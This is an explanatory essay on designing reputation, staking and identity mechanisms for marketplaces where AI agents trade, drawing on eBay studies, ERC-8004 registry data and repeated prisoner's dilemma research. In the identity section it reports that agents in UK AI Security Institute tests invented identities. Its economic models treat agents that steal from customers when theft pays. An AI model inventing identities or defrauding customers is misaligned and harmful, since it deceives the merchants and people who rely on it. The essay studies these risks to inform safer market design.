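The agent's record has two parts, both between 0 and 1. The level measures how good its ratings are, and the depth measures how much recent activity they are based on. Together they determine the agent's volume, the value of the business that customers entrust to it in a period. In Gatta and colleagues' simulations, volume is the square root of level times depth. An agent with a level of 0.9 and a depth of 0.1 therefore has a volume of 0.3, and raising its depth to 0.9 raises its volume to 0.9.

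In each period, the agent can work honestly or steal. Honest work earns a fee on the volume, and the agent can spend more on quality to improve its future ratings. Theft brings in a much larger share of the volume at once, but the agent then has to continue with a damaged record or pay to start again.

Suppose the honest fee is 6% and a theft takes 70%, as in the simulations, and s = 0.9 replaces Gatta and colleagues' discount factor. Suppose also that reputation changes very slowly and that starting again costs the agent a net $50. An agent that handles $100 per period can expect $6/(1 − 0.9) = $60 from honest work but only $70 − $50 = $20 from stealing and starting again, so it stays honest. An agent that handles $1,000 per period can expect $600 from honest work but $700 − $50 = $650 from theft, so it steals, even though it gives up ten times as much honest income.

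Without a stake, temptation rises with reputation when the share the agent can steal is greater than the fee divided by 1 − s. This is true in the example, where the agent can steal 0.7 of the volume and the honest fees are worth 0.6 of it. If s were 0.95, the honest fees would be worth 1.2 times the volume, and a better reputation would make the agent more reliable. The formula holds only when reputation changes slowly. In the simulations with faster changes, temptation rises with reputation in some situations and falls in others.

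### Letting a thief keep part of its reputation

Gatta and colleagues compare an agent that keeps its old name after a theft with one that has to start again under a new one. Suppose an agent has a level and depth of 0.9, and each period's rating makes up 10% of the new level. If a theft earns a rating of zero, the agent's level falls to 0.81 and its depth hardly changes. By the formula in the simulations, its volume falls from 0.9 to about 0.86, a loss of about 5% of its business. If it had to start again at the simulated newcomer's level and depth of 0.01, it would lose about 99%.

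An agent that keeps more of its reputation after a theft has more reason to steal. Gatta and colleagues prove this for the case where a given reputation is worth the same whether or not a thief must restart its reputation. When they drop that assumption and solve the full model numerically, requiring a restart still generally leaves fewer situations in which theft is profitable.

A marketplace that simply averages a theft into a long run of good ratings therefore punishes the theft too lightly. Making the thief start again without a record helps only if newcomers get little business. Where names are free, a thief can keep its old name or take a new one, so a designer has to make both options unattractive.

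### How large a stake should be

A marketplace can also require a stake, a bond that grows with the volume an agent handles and that the agent loses if it steals. Gatta and colleagues calculate a threshold by comparing what the agent earns from theft and from honest work in a single period. The terms are:

- θ, the share of the volume that the agent can steal
- f, the honest fee as a share of the volume
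- κS, the stake as a share of the volume
- κR, the cost of starting again
- a, the income that each unit of staked money could have earned elsewhere
- v, the volume, which reaches its maximum v(1,1) when level and depth are both 1

Theft earns (θ − κS)v − κR, and honest work earns fv − aκSv before any spending on quality. At the largest volume, the two are equal when

κS = [θ − f − κR/v(1,1)]/(1 − a)

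Suppose an agent can steal half of what it handles, earns a 5% fee and pays 0.1 to start again. Its largest volume is 1, and staked money could earn 2% elsewhere. The threshold stake is then (0.5 − 0.05 − 0.1)/0.98, or about 0.36. If the largest volume is $10,000, the agent would have to lock up about $3,600. It would earn a $500 fee and give up about $71 of other income.

If starting again were free, the threshold would rise to 0.46. At half the maximum volume, the same formula gives about 0.26, because starting again costs more relative to what the agent can steal. A small agent may therefore need no stake.

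The threshold doesn't account for future trade. An honest agent usually has more valuable trade ahead of it than one that has just stolen, so a smaller stake might be enough, except for an agent that is about to leave the market. The threshold also leaves out the cost of doing good work, which theft avoids. If that cost were 2% of the volume, the stake would have to be about 0.38. Finally, the threshold is calculated as if the marketplace catches every theft. If 20% of thefts went unpunished, the required stake would be about 0.45.

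Gatta and colleagues show that raising an honest agent's stake never increases the effort it puts into its work and can reduce that effort. Locking up more money lowers the agent's profit on each unit of business, so it has less reason to invest in attracting more business. They recommend the smallest stake that prevents theft, and note that paying interest on staked money would reduce the problem.

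### How agents prove who they are in late 2026

An agent's claim about who it is is weak evidence of its identity. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents in its tests had invented identities. A merchant therefore needs evidence that the agent can't make up, and current systems provide different kinds.

ERC-8004, proposed in August 2025, is a standard for registering agents on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Its identity registry gives each agent a unique token and records which wallet controls it. The token can also link to a description of the agent. As Gatta and colleagues point out, registration gives an agent a lasting identity within the system but doesn't tie the agent to an accountable person or company.

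*A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) examines the first 10,000 registrations. All took place within 7.7 hours on 29 January 2026, and one transaction registered 182 agents. Only 394 wallets held the 10,000 agents, and the ten largest wallets held 51%. One person can have many wallets, so the agents may belong to fewer than 394 people. Only 72 agents had a description that Liu could retrieve and read.

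In roughly the first two weeks, 1,816 of the agents moved to a different wallet. Some of these moves may have been between wallets with the same owner, but they show that an agent's record can pass to a new controller. A customer who trusts the record may then be dealing with somebody who did nothing to earn it. These agents were registered in the registry's first hours and may not be typical of later ones. The registry also holds customer feedback, which has problems with false reports.

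"Know your agent" credentials, named after banks' "know your customer" checks, are meant to link an agent to its principal. An issuer checks a person's documents or a company's registration, then signs a digital statement that a particular agent acts for that person or company. A merchant can check the signature and ask the agent to prove that it holds the matching secret key. If the principal is a company, the credential should also identify the people who control it. Otherwise they can dissolve the company, form another and get a new credential.

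Visa and Mastercard both announced schemes for agents in 2025. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets an approved agent sign its messages so that a merchant can recognise it. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives a registered agent a payment token in place of the customer's card number. x402, a system for paying over the web with digital currency, requires much less of an agent. According to Gatta and colleagues, it lets software pay without a traditional account.

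| Method | What it proves | What it leaves open | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERC-8004 registration | Which wallet controls this agent identity | Who owns the wallet, and how many other agents they run | No real name needed, but anyone who links the wallet to a person can read its public history |
| Know-your-agent credential | An issuer has checked the principal behind the agent | Whether the principal asked for this purchase | The issuer knows the principal, and merchants can link purchases made with the same credential |
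| Card-network scheme | The network recognises the agent and a card account stands behind the payment | Whether the agent understood what the customer wanted | The network can connect the customer, the agent and the merchant |
| x402 payment | The payer had the money and sent it | Who the payer is, and whether they have cheated before | Little at the time of payment, though payments on a public blockchain can be traced |

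None of these proves that an agent will behave well. They make it possible to attach a record to an identity, and how easy whitewashing is depends on which identity is chosen. If a principal runs 20 agents and each has a separate record, the principal can let one cheat, retire it and carry on with the other 19. If the record is attached to the principal instead, one agent's cheating also counts against the others.

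A record can be tied to a principal without every merchant knowing the principal's name. An issuer could use blind signatures to give each principal one identifier per marketplace, and the principal would register all its agents under that identifier. The marketplace could then ban the principal without knowing who it is, and two marketplaces couldn't match their records using the identifiers alone. But if nobody can uncover the name after a serious fraud, the victims have nobody to sue and can recover at most the stake.

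## Getting truthful reports

A cheat who can't change her name can still keep a good reputation if her victims stay silent or her friends post enough praise to outweigh the complaints. Most online markets rely on buyers for reports, but a buyer gains almost nothing from writing one. Evidence from eBay shows how much these reports can be worth to a seller and how they go wrong.

### What a good record is worth

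In the early 2000s, an eBay buyer could give a seller a positive, neutral or negative rating after each auction. eBay counted the people who had left positive ratings, subtracted those who had left negative ones, and showed the result on each of the seller's listings.

Sellers with high scores may also have better goods or write better descriptions, so comparing their prices with other sellers' can overstate what the score is worth. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) avoided this problem by having one dealer sell under several names. John Swanson, a co-author who sold vintage postcards, had a score above 2,000 and only one negative rating. He opened seven new accounts and put together 200 pairs of similar lots. He chose at random which lot in each pair to sell under his old name and which under a new one, and listed the two in different weeks so that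 buyers wouldn't notice.

Swanson sold 63% of the lots under his old name and 56% under the new ones. Resnick and colleagues estimate that buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more when he sold under the old name, or about $1.20 on the median price of $15. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from a 1% discount to a 19% premium. Some of the premium may come from past customers, who accounted for 24% of the bidding under his old name and 11% under the new ones.

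A premium of this size is a weak deterrent unless the seller expects to trade for a long time. Suppose she can take a buyer's money and keep postcards worth $15, and her only penalty is losing the $1.20 premium on each later sale. Honesty would earn her more only if she expected at least 13 more sales. The real number could be lower because sellers with new names also sell fewer lots, or higher because she could rebuild her score.

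Resnick and colleagues then tested how complaints affect a new seller's sales. They bought lots from three of the new accounts and left one or two negative ratings on each, saying that the goods were not as described. Swanson then listed 35 more pairs of lots. The accounts with complaints sold 14 lots and the clean ones sold 16. The account with complaints did better in 11 pairs, the clean account did better in 9, and the rest were ties. The test was too small to rule out a modest effect, but buyers seem to have ignored useful information. In earlier eBay data, 2.5% of sales by fairly new sellers who already had a neutral or negative rating led to another, compared with 0.7% of sales by those with clean records.

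Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers looked only at the score on the listing. One complaint against a seller with 12 positive ratings lowered her score from 12 to 11, and a buyer had to click through to find out why.

Other eBay data suggest that a first complaint can sharply reduce a seller's sales. Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed sellers over time and found that their sales went from growing by 5% a week to shrinking by 8% a week after the first negative rating. If those rates lasted for four weeks, a seller who started with 100 sales a week would end up with 72 instead of 122. Later complaints had much less effect. In an early version of the study, which Resnick and colleagues cite, the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began to display it in 2003, which supports the idea that buyers had not been looking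 for this information before then.

Cabral and Hortaçsu did not assign complaints at random, so some of the fall in sales may have come from worse service rather than the rating itself. They also found that sellers received more complaints than usual just before leaving eBay. Some sellers may have stopped caring about their records, but sellers whose service is failing may also be more likely to leave.

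### Silence and retaliation

In the early eBay data that Resnick and colleagues describe, sellers received negative ratings only about 1% of the time, and about half of buyers left no rating. Unhappy buyers are also less likely than happy ones to leave a rating (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024, *Learning from Online Ratings*). Some customers leave praise they don't mean. Andrey Fradkin and co-authors found that 20% of Airbnb guests who privately said they would not recommend a host still gave a favourable public rating.

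Some eBay buyers were afraid of retaliation. A seller could wait for the buyer's rating and, if it was negative, give the buyer a negative rating in return. eBay combined the ratings people received as buyers and as sellers, so a buyer who also sold things could lose business for leaving an honest negative rating.

In *Engineering Trust*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2013) used laboratory markets to test ways of preventing this. One hid both ratings until each side had submitted one or the deadline had passed, so neither could respond to the other. Another let buyers give additional ratings that sellers could not answer. They found that changing the flow of feedback could make records more accurate and lead to more trust and more efficient trade. In 2008 eBay went further and stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers. This protected honest complaints but left sellers with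 less defence against buyers who threaten a bad rating to get a discount.

Many unhappy buyers don't bother to complain, even when they have no fear of retaliation. Nosko and Tadelis, in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, treat buyers' silence as information. Their measure, "effective percent positive", divides a seller's positive ratings by her total sales rather than by her total ratings. The table compares two invented sellers with 1,000 sales each. It assumes that 72% of satisfied buyers leave a positive rating and that dissatisfied buyers never do.

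| | Seller A | Seller B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive ratings | 600 | 700 |
| Negative ratings | 12 | 2 |
| Positive share of ratings | 98.0% | 99.7% |
| Effective percent positive | 60% | 70% |
| Estimated dissatisfied buyers | 167 | 28 |

The usual percentages make the sellers look almost equally good, but A has six times as many dissatisfied buyers. Only 7% of A's 167 dissatisfied buyers complained. If A had cheated all of them, her missed-betrayal rate would be 93%. With a survival probability of 0.9 and no false marks, a ban after one mark would deter cheating only for temptations up to 0.63, compared with 9 if every victim complained.

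A buyer who has a bad experience may blame eBay as well as the seller. Digitopoly's *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014) points out that the buyer may then leave the site without rating anyone, so honest sellers lose a customer and other buyers get no warning. Nosko and Tadelis tested their measure of seller quality by changing eBay's search results so that some buyers saw more listings from sellers who scored well on it. These buyers were significantly more likely than a control group to buy on eBay again, according to Chicago Booth's *Making bid for more accurate eBay seller profiles*.

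Sellers in the experiment could not see the measure. If eBay published it, sellers would have a reason to pester satisfied buyers for ratings, and a missing rating would then be less informative. The measure can also be unfair to sellers whose customers rarely leave ratings. A collector may enjoy reviewing a rare postcard, but someone who buys a phone cable may not bother to leave a rating.

### Bought praise and invented reviewers

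Sellers can also buy good reviews. In *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio tracked Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers through private Facebook groups. Each recruit bought the product and left a five-star review, which looked to Amazon like a real customer's, and the seller then refunded the purchase. The products' average ratings and sales rose for a short time. After the sellers stopped buying reviews, the ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for new products. This suggests that many of the products were poor and that the fake reviews had misled people into buying them.

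On ERC-8004, the blockchain registry for AI agents, anyone can create a new wallet and rate an agent with it. The registry stops owners from rating an agent with the wallet that owns it, but they can use another one. The result is Sybil praise, in which one party uses many fake identities to recommend itself. Liu found 980 feedback records for the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum, and a single wallet had written 645 of them.

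Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied all the feedback on three blockchains from the registry's launch in early 2026 until 13 May. They checked each record for proof of payment or a link to a task, and flagged reviewers whose wallets were first funded from the same source.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
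| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Records with no payment proof or task link | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as suspect | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents with feedback left after removing suspect reviewers | 84.2% | 22.1% | 13.2% |

The registry doesn't require proof of payment, so a review without it isn't necessarily fake. Xiong and colleagues therefore checked whether reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of payment that x402, the web payment system, uses. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the feedback. The test would miss reviewers who had paid in some other way.

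The flags are also imperfect. A shared source of money does not prove that one person controls two wallets, because two strangers could have received their first coins from the same company. But the largest groups also gave many agents the same scores and labels, which looks more like automated rating than ratings from independent customers.

These ratings are cheap to post and can change a score a lot. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, and the highest possible rating is 100, the number of perfect ratings needed to raise the average to 90 is

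k = n × (90 − m)/10

rounded up. An agent with two ratings that average 85 needs one more, and this is also the number that the median agent needs on each of the three blockchains. An agent with 100 ratings that average 80 needs 100 more, which would cost about 27 cents on Base. The median agent on Base for which Xiong and colleagues could trace any payments had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of posting one rating.

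The real registry is even easier to manipulate because it doesn't limit ratings to a scale of 0 to 100. The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 records and an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero. Even honest ratings are hard to compare because reviewers use different scales. Some give four stars out of five, others give 86 out of 100, and hundreds of records contain revenue in dollars.

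After Xiong and colleagues removed the suspect reviewers, the median score of agents that still had feedback fell by 11 points on Ethereum but rose by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. The rise could have happened without sabotage, because most ratings on BNB Smart Chain are between 70 and 80, and a reviewer who gives such ratings in bulk lowers the score of any agent whose other ratings are higher.

The registry's designers warn against using a plain average of all ratings. They expect users to choose which reviewers to trust and expect other systems to rate the reviewers. Xiong and colleagues found that those systems did not yet exist.

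### Paying reporters to tell the truth

A marketplace can pay for reports, but a flat fee rewards false reports as much as true ones. In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed instead paying each reporter according to how well his report predicts another reporter's. Jurca and Faltings (2007) describe this method in *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms*.

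Suppose half of all sellers are good and satisfy 90% of their buyers, and the other half satisfy only 40%. Tom and Raj buy from the same seller, without knowing which kind she is.

1. Tom learns something about the seller from his own purchase. If he is satisfied, there is a 75% chance that Raj will be too. If he isn't, the chance is 47%.
2. Tom sends in his report. The marketplace treats "good" as a forecast of 75% and "bad" as a forecast of 47%.
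3. Raj sends in his own report, and the marketplace pays Tom more if the forecast was close. In this example it pays 1 minus the square of the error.

| Tom's report | Payment if Raj reports "good" | Payment if Raj reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Bad | 0.72 | 0.78 |

If Tom is dissatisfied and Raj is honest, Tom can expect 0.75 for the truth and 0.68 for false praise. If Tom is satisfied, he can expect 0.81 for the truth and 0.74 for a false complaint. In both cases he can expect more from telling the truth, even though the marketplace never finds out what happened.

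The difference is only about 0.075, so a bribe can easily outweigh it. If the seller offers Tom $1 for praise, each unit in the table must be worth at least $13.25. The marketplace can subtract the same amount from every payment without changing Tom's choice. But even if it lowers the smallest payment to zero, it will still spend $4 to $5 per report, which is a lot for a $15 lot of postcards. Jurca and Faltings had earlier found ways to calculate smaller payments.

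Tom's best choice also depends on what Raj does. If Raj praises every seller, Tom gets 0.94 for praise and 0.72 for a complaint, so he earns more by praising every seller too. If Tom controls Raj's account, he can collect both payments without buying anything useful.

Jurca and Faltings also point out that the method relies on a seller treating all her buyers alike, so that one buyer's experience helps predict another's. If she can choose whom to cheat, she may cheat Tom and treat Raj well. Tom's bad experience then may not help him predict Raj's report, and the payments no longer guarantee honest reports.

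For markets like this, they propose asking the seller first:

1. The marketplace asks the seller whether anything went wrong. If she admits a failure, she refunds the buyer and gets no negative report.
2. If she claims that she delivered good service, the buyer gives his own report.
3. If he contradicts her, one of them must be lying, and the marketplace penalises both. The complaint goes on her record, and he pays a small fine.

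The fine discourages false complaints, but it also makes honest ones cost money. A regular customer may still pay it, because if he complains every time the seller cheats him, she will learn that the fine won't stop him and will start treating him properly. This could work for a firm that uses the same delivery company every week, but it helps little on a site like eBay, where most buyers and sellers dealt with each other only once.

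Even a regular customer may put up with some cheating. Suppose good service is worth $20 to him, the seller charges $10, and a reliable competitor charges $12. He would gain $8 per order from the competitor. If the seller cheats him on one order in ten, he gets $18 of value on average for $10, which is also a gain of $8, so he has no reason to leave. If the competitor charged less, the seller couldn't cheat as often without giving him a reason to switch.

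### Weighting reporters by their own standing

Another approach is to give more weight to reports from people who are themselves trusted. EigenTrust, which Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina published in 2003, does this for file-sharing networks, where some users pass off bad files as good ones. It can be used for trade in the same way:

1. Each trader counts her good deals with every other trader and subtracts the bad ones. Negative totals become zero.
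2. She divides each total by the sum of all her totals. Everyone's ratings now add up to 1, so nobody gains influence by handing out more praise.
3. All traders start with an equal share of trust. In each round, they pass on their share in proportion to their ratings.
4. The system also reserves part of the trust in each round, here 20%, for traders whom its designers already trust.
5. The rounds continue until the shares stop changing.

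Suppose Dana is the trader the designers trust, Eli is honest, and Finn sometimes cheats. Dana and Eli have had nine good deals with each other. Each has also had three good deals and two bad ones with Finn, for a net total of 1. Finn was satisfied with all ten of his deals.

| Ratings given by | Dana | Eli | Finn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | – | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Eli | 0.9 | – | 0.1 |
| Finn | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |

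After one round, Dana has 57% of the trust, Eli has 37% and Finn has 5%. The shares eventually settle at 52%, 40% and 7%. Dana's opinion then counts about seven times as much as Finn's.

Now suppose Finn creates a fake trader, Gus, and the two give all their praise to each other. Their combined share rises to 29%. Creating a thousand fakes would gain Finn nothing more, because the trust must still come from Dana and Eli, and a fifth of it leaves his group every round. Without the 20% reserved for Dana, trust would flow into the group and never leave, and Finn would end up with all of it.

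EigenTrust therefore depends on choosing the right traders to trust at the start. Because negative totals become zero, it also does not distinguish a trader who has cheated everybody from a stranger. The shares only rank traders, so a share of 40% does not mean that Eli has a 40% chance of being honest.

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) uses a similar network to limit how much money agents can lose. Each agent sets a limit on how much money it trusts another with, and a payment can go through only if a chain of these limits can cover it. If the honest agents have only two links to a dishonest group, each with a limit of $10, they can have at most $20 at risk with that group at any time, however many fake agents it contains and however highly they rate each other. The system reserves part of the limit for each payment, then frees it if the buyer is satisfied or removes it permanently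 after a negative report.

A malicious buyer could use false complaints to destroy other agents' limits, but he first has to pay honest agents and get credit with them, and each complaint uses up some of that credit. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, the losses stayed within the limits. Approving a typical payment cost about $0.04 to $0.21 on Ethereum, which is small for a $100 order but far too much for an agent that charges a few cents.

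### What better feedback would cost

Xiong and colleagues proposed several changes to ERC-8004 but did not build them or estimate their costs. Their data show some of the trade-offs.

| Proposal | What it would prevent | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a unit and range for each type of rating | Averages that mix stars, percentages and dollars | Developers have less freedom to create their own measures |
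| Use a median or trimmed average, and limit each reviewer's influence | One extreme rating, or one reviewer, deciding a score | Does little for agents with few ratings |
| Require proof of a payment or task | Ratings from wallets that never used the agent | Almost all existing feedback would fail the test |
| Require a stake from reviewers, or give more weight to larger payments | Ratings that cost less than they are worth | Poorer customers and small buyers have less say |
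| Limit the influence of each principal or group of linked wallets | Sybil praise | Unrelated reviewers may count as one |

Taking the median of an agent's ratings would stop the attack that used a rating of −155,000. But rated agents on Base average only about four ratings each, and an attacker can outvote four honest reviewers with five fake ones for about 1.4 cents. The median is therefore of little use without a limit on fake reviewers.

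Proof of payment also doesn't guarantee that a review is honest. An owner can pay his own agent from another wallet and leave a glowing review, and he gets the money back minus fees. If a marketplace takes a 5% commission, faking $1,000 of business costs him $50. Weighting reviews by the amount paid therefore makes fraud more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

A stake that reviewers forfeit for posting a false review can deter lying if somebody can tell which reviews are false. Suppose a false review is worth $10 to the person who posts it, and investigators catch one in five. The stake must be at least $50 to deter him. If investigators also wrongly punish 2% of honest reviewers, a $50 stake costs an honest reviewer $1 per review on average, and many will stop writing reviews.

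Sellers could instead stake money on their own claims, so that buyers would depend less on reviews. *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (Mehta, Nichols and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 250 people and about 5,000 rounds of advertised sales, in which staked claims limited deception. As with any bond, someone still has to check what the seller delivered.

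## Forgiving a partner when mistakes happen

Two traders who deal with each other every week don't need other people's reports, because each remembers how the other has behaved. But they still have to decide whether a bad delivery was deliberate or an honest mistake. A trader who punishes every bad delivery can ruin a relationship that both sides value.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Economists and biologists study this problem with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can betray the other. Suppose Nina and Omar swap goods by post every week. Each decides whether to send good stock ("cooperate") or worthless stock ("defect") before seeing what the other sent.

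| | Omar cooperates | Omar defects |
|---|---|---|
| Nina cooperates | 3 each | Nina 0, Omar 5 |
| Nina defects | Nina 5, Omar 0 | 1 each |

The usual letters for these payoffs are T = 5 for defecting on a cooperator, R = 3 for mutual cooperation, P = 1 for mutual defection and S = 0 for cooperating with a defector. The temptation, as used so far, is T − R, or 2. If Nina and Omar play only once, each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and earn 1.

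If they play repeatedly, each can respond to what happened before. Four rules for doing this have received much of the attention:

- **Grim trigger** cooperates until either player defects, then defects forever.
- **Tit for tat** cooperates in the first round, then copies the partner's last move.
- **Generous tit for tat** does the same, except that it answers a defection with cooperation some fraction of the time.
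- **Win-stay, lose-shift**, also called Pavlov, starts by cooperating. It repeats its last move after earning 3 or 5 and switches after earning 0 or 1.

Tit for tat became famous by winning two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran, the first with 14 entries and the second with 63. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod’s second tournament*, reran the second tournament 25,000 times with the surviving programs, and tit for tat won 63% of the reruns. But the programs in these games never made a move by mistake.

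### How one mistake becomes a feud

*Include noise*, part of the documentation for Axelrod-Python, a software library that runs these games, gives an example of two tit-for-tat players who make mistakes. In the table, C means cooperate, D means defect, and bold marks a mistake.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | C | C | C | **D** | C | D | C | D | D | D |
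| Omar | C | C | C | C | D | C | D | **D** | D | D |
| Nina's payoff | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Omar's payoff | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Nina defects by accident in round 4. Omar copies her defection in round 5, while Nina copies his cooperation from round 4. They then take turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 per round instead of the 3 they earned before. In round 8, Omar defects by mistake when he should have cooperated. Each then copies the other's defection, so both earn 1 per round until one of them makes another mistake.

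A mistake during a feud is equally likely to hit the player who was about to defect, which restores cooperation, or the one who was about to cooperate, which leads to mutual defection. A mistake in either of those states starts the feud again. Over a long relationship, the pair therefore spends half its time feuding, a quarter cooperating and a quarter in mutual defection. Each player averages

½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 3 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25

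Two tit for tat players who sometimes make mistakes eventually do no better than if they chose their moves by tossing coins. Rarer mistakes delay this decline but don't change the final result. If 1% of moves go wrong, each player can expect a payoff of about 2.9 in the tenth round, 2.6 in the fiftieth and 2.4 in the hundredth. Tit for tat is therefore much riskier for partners of many years than for people who expect to trade ten times.

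### How much to forgive

A generous player can end the feud by ignoring a defection. If Nina and Omar each forgive a third of the other's defections, a mistake leads to two further defections on average, compared with nine if they each forgive a tenth.

This is a reason to forgive often, but Nina could take advantage of it in two ways. She could defect once and then go back to cooperating. She gains T − R now, and with probability 1 − g Omar retaliates in the next round, which costs her R − S. Cheating doesn't pay if

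T − R ≤ (1 − g)(R − S), or g ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S)

With these payoffs, the limit is 1 − 2/3, or one third. She could also defect every time. She would then get T whenever he forgives her and P whenever he doesn't, which is no better than cooperating if

gT + (1 − g)P ≤ R, or g ≤ (R − P)/(T − P)

This limit is one half. Omar has to stay within both limits, so he can safely forgive at most one defection in three. If he forgave half of them, Nina would gain 2 from each single defection and lose only 1.5 on average. He also has to forgive unpredictably. If he forgave exactly every third defection, she would defect on purpose whenever she knew he would forgive the next one.

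These limits assume that the two expect to keep dealing indefinitely. If the chance of another deal between them is s, Nina may never face the retaliation, and the first limit becomes

g ≤ 1 − (T − R)/[s(R − S)]

The highest safe rate falls to about 26% when s is 0.9 and to zero when s is two thirds.

Win-stay, lose-shift recovers differently. After defecting by mistake, Nina earns 5 and defects again. Omar earned 0, so he switches to defecting. Both now earn 1, so both switch back to cooperating. *Beyond tit-for-tat*, from the University of Maryland, points out that the rule also exploits partners who always cooperate, because once it has defected on one by accident, it keeps defecting. But it copes badly with a partner who always defects, because it cooperates every second round.

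The table compares the four rules. The middle column gives the long-run average when both players use the same rule and 1% of moves go wrong. The last column gives the average a permanent defector would get against the rule if no moves went wrong.

| Rule | Two players using it | A permanent defector facing it |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| Tit for tat | 2.25 | 1.00 |
| Generous tit for tat, g = 1/3 | 2.97 | 2.33 |
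| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.95 | 3.00 |

The rules that recover well from mistakes also let a defector earn more. A permanent defector facing win-stay, lose-shift earns exactly as much as an honest player would, so a slightly higher T would make defecting worthwhile.

### Which rules did well in simulations

In 1992, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated populations in which rules that earned more became more common. When players occasionally made mistakes, generous tit for tat, which forgave about a third of defections, eventually replaced tit for tat. But these players could respond only to their partner's last move, which ruled out win-stay, lose-shift. In a later model where players met only their neighbours, selection favoured even more generosity.

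Nowak and Sigmund then let players also consider their own last move. In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993), they report that win-stay, lose-shift did unexpectedly well in simulations with mutation and selection.

Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found instead that win-stay, lose-shift was not robust, and that generous tit for tat worked very well against players who had not adapted to mistakes. Against players who had adapted, "contrite" tit for tat did better still. A contrite player who defects by accident accepts the retaliation without defecting in return. If Nina had done this after round 4, Omar would have defected once in round 5 and both would have cooperated from round 6.

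Contrition doesn't require anyone to excuse a deliberate betrayal, so it is harder to exploit than generosity. But it works only if Nina knows that she made a mistake. If she sent good stock and the post office lost it, Omar's retaliation will look to her like an unprovoked attack, and contrition won't stop the feud.

The results depend heavily on which other rules are in the population. When Knight and colleagues reran Axelrod's second tournament with a 1% chance of reversing each move, tit for tat no longer won. The average rate of cooperation fell from 75% to 65%, and the new winner cooperated only 61% of the time, compared with 70% for tit for tat. A player facing many uncooperative rivals may therefore do better by cooperating slightly less than average.

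Otto Borufsen's entry, one of those that overtook tit for tat, combines forgiveness with a check on its partner. It has ways to break out of mutual defection and alternating revenge. Every 25 rounds, it also checks how often its partner has cooperated and starts defecting if the partner seems random or hostile. Knight and colleagues caution that the test with mistakes is a little unfair, since many entrants would have planned for mistakes if they had known.

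### How people forgave in the laboratory

A trader has to choose when to start punishing a partner and when to stop. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), call a player "lenient" who waits for a second or third defection before punishing, and "forgiving" who returns to cooperation after punishing. A rule can have either quality without the other.

| | Returns to cooperation | Never returns |
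|---|---|---|
| Punishes the first defection | Tit for tat | Grim trigger |
| Waits for more | Tit for two tats, which defects only after two defections in a row | Lenient grim, which gives up for good after two or three bad rounds in a row |

Fudenberg and colleagues had 384 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in a laboratory at Harvard. A player who cooperated lost 2 points, and the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the treatment. After each round there was a 7/8 chance of another, so games averaged about eight rounds. In the four main treatments, the computer reversed one move in eight at random. Players learned when this happened to their own move, but they couldn't tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate. After each game, everyone was matched with a partner they hadn't played before.

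The researchers then estimated which rules best explained people's choices in their last four games. Always cooperating counts as both lenient and forgiving.

| Benefit to partner | Moves reversed | Rate of cooperation | Share of lenient rules | Share of forgiving rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 32% | 18% | 31% |
| 4 | 1 in 8 | 49% | 62% | 29% |
| 5 | 1 in 8 | 61% | 60% | 44% |
| 8 | 1 in 8 | 59% | 63% | 57% |
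| 8 | 1 in 16 | 82% | 82% | 78% |
| 8 | None | 78% | 40% | 53% |

When the benefit was only 3, no set of strategies could make cooperation worthwhile for an individual player, and always defecting was the most common strategy and earned the most. In the other treatments with mistakes, at least 60% of players were lenient, compared with 40% when there were no mistakes. Many said they had given a partner the benefit of the doubt. Players who shared more money in a separate task at the end were no more lenient than others, so players seem to have been lenient more for strategic reasons than out of kindness.

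Leniency helps because accidents are common at this error rate. In eight-round games between two grim-trigger players, an accident ends cooperation 88% of the time. If both players instead wait for two bad rounds in a row before defecting, the figure is 29%.

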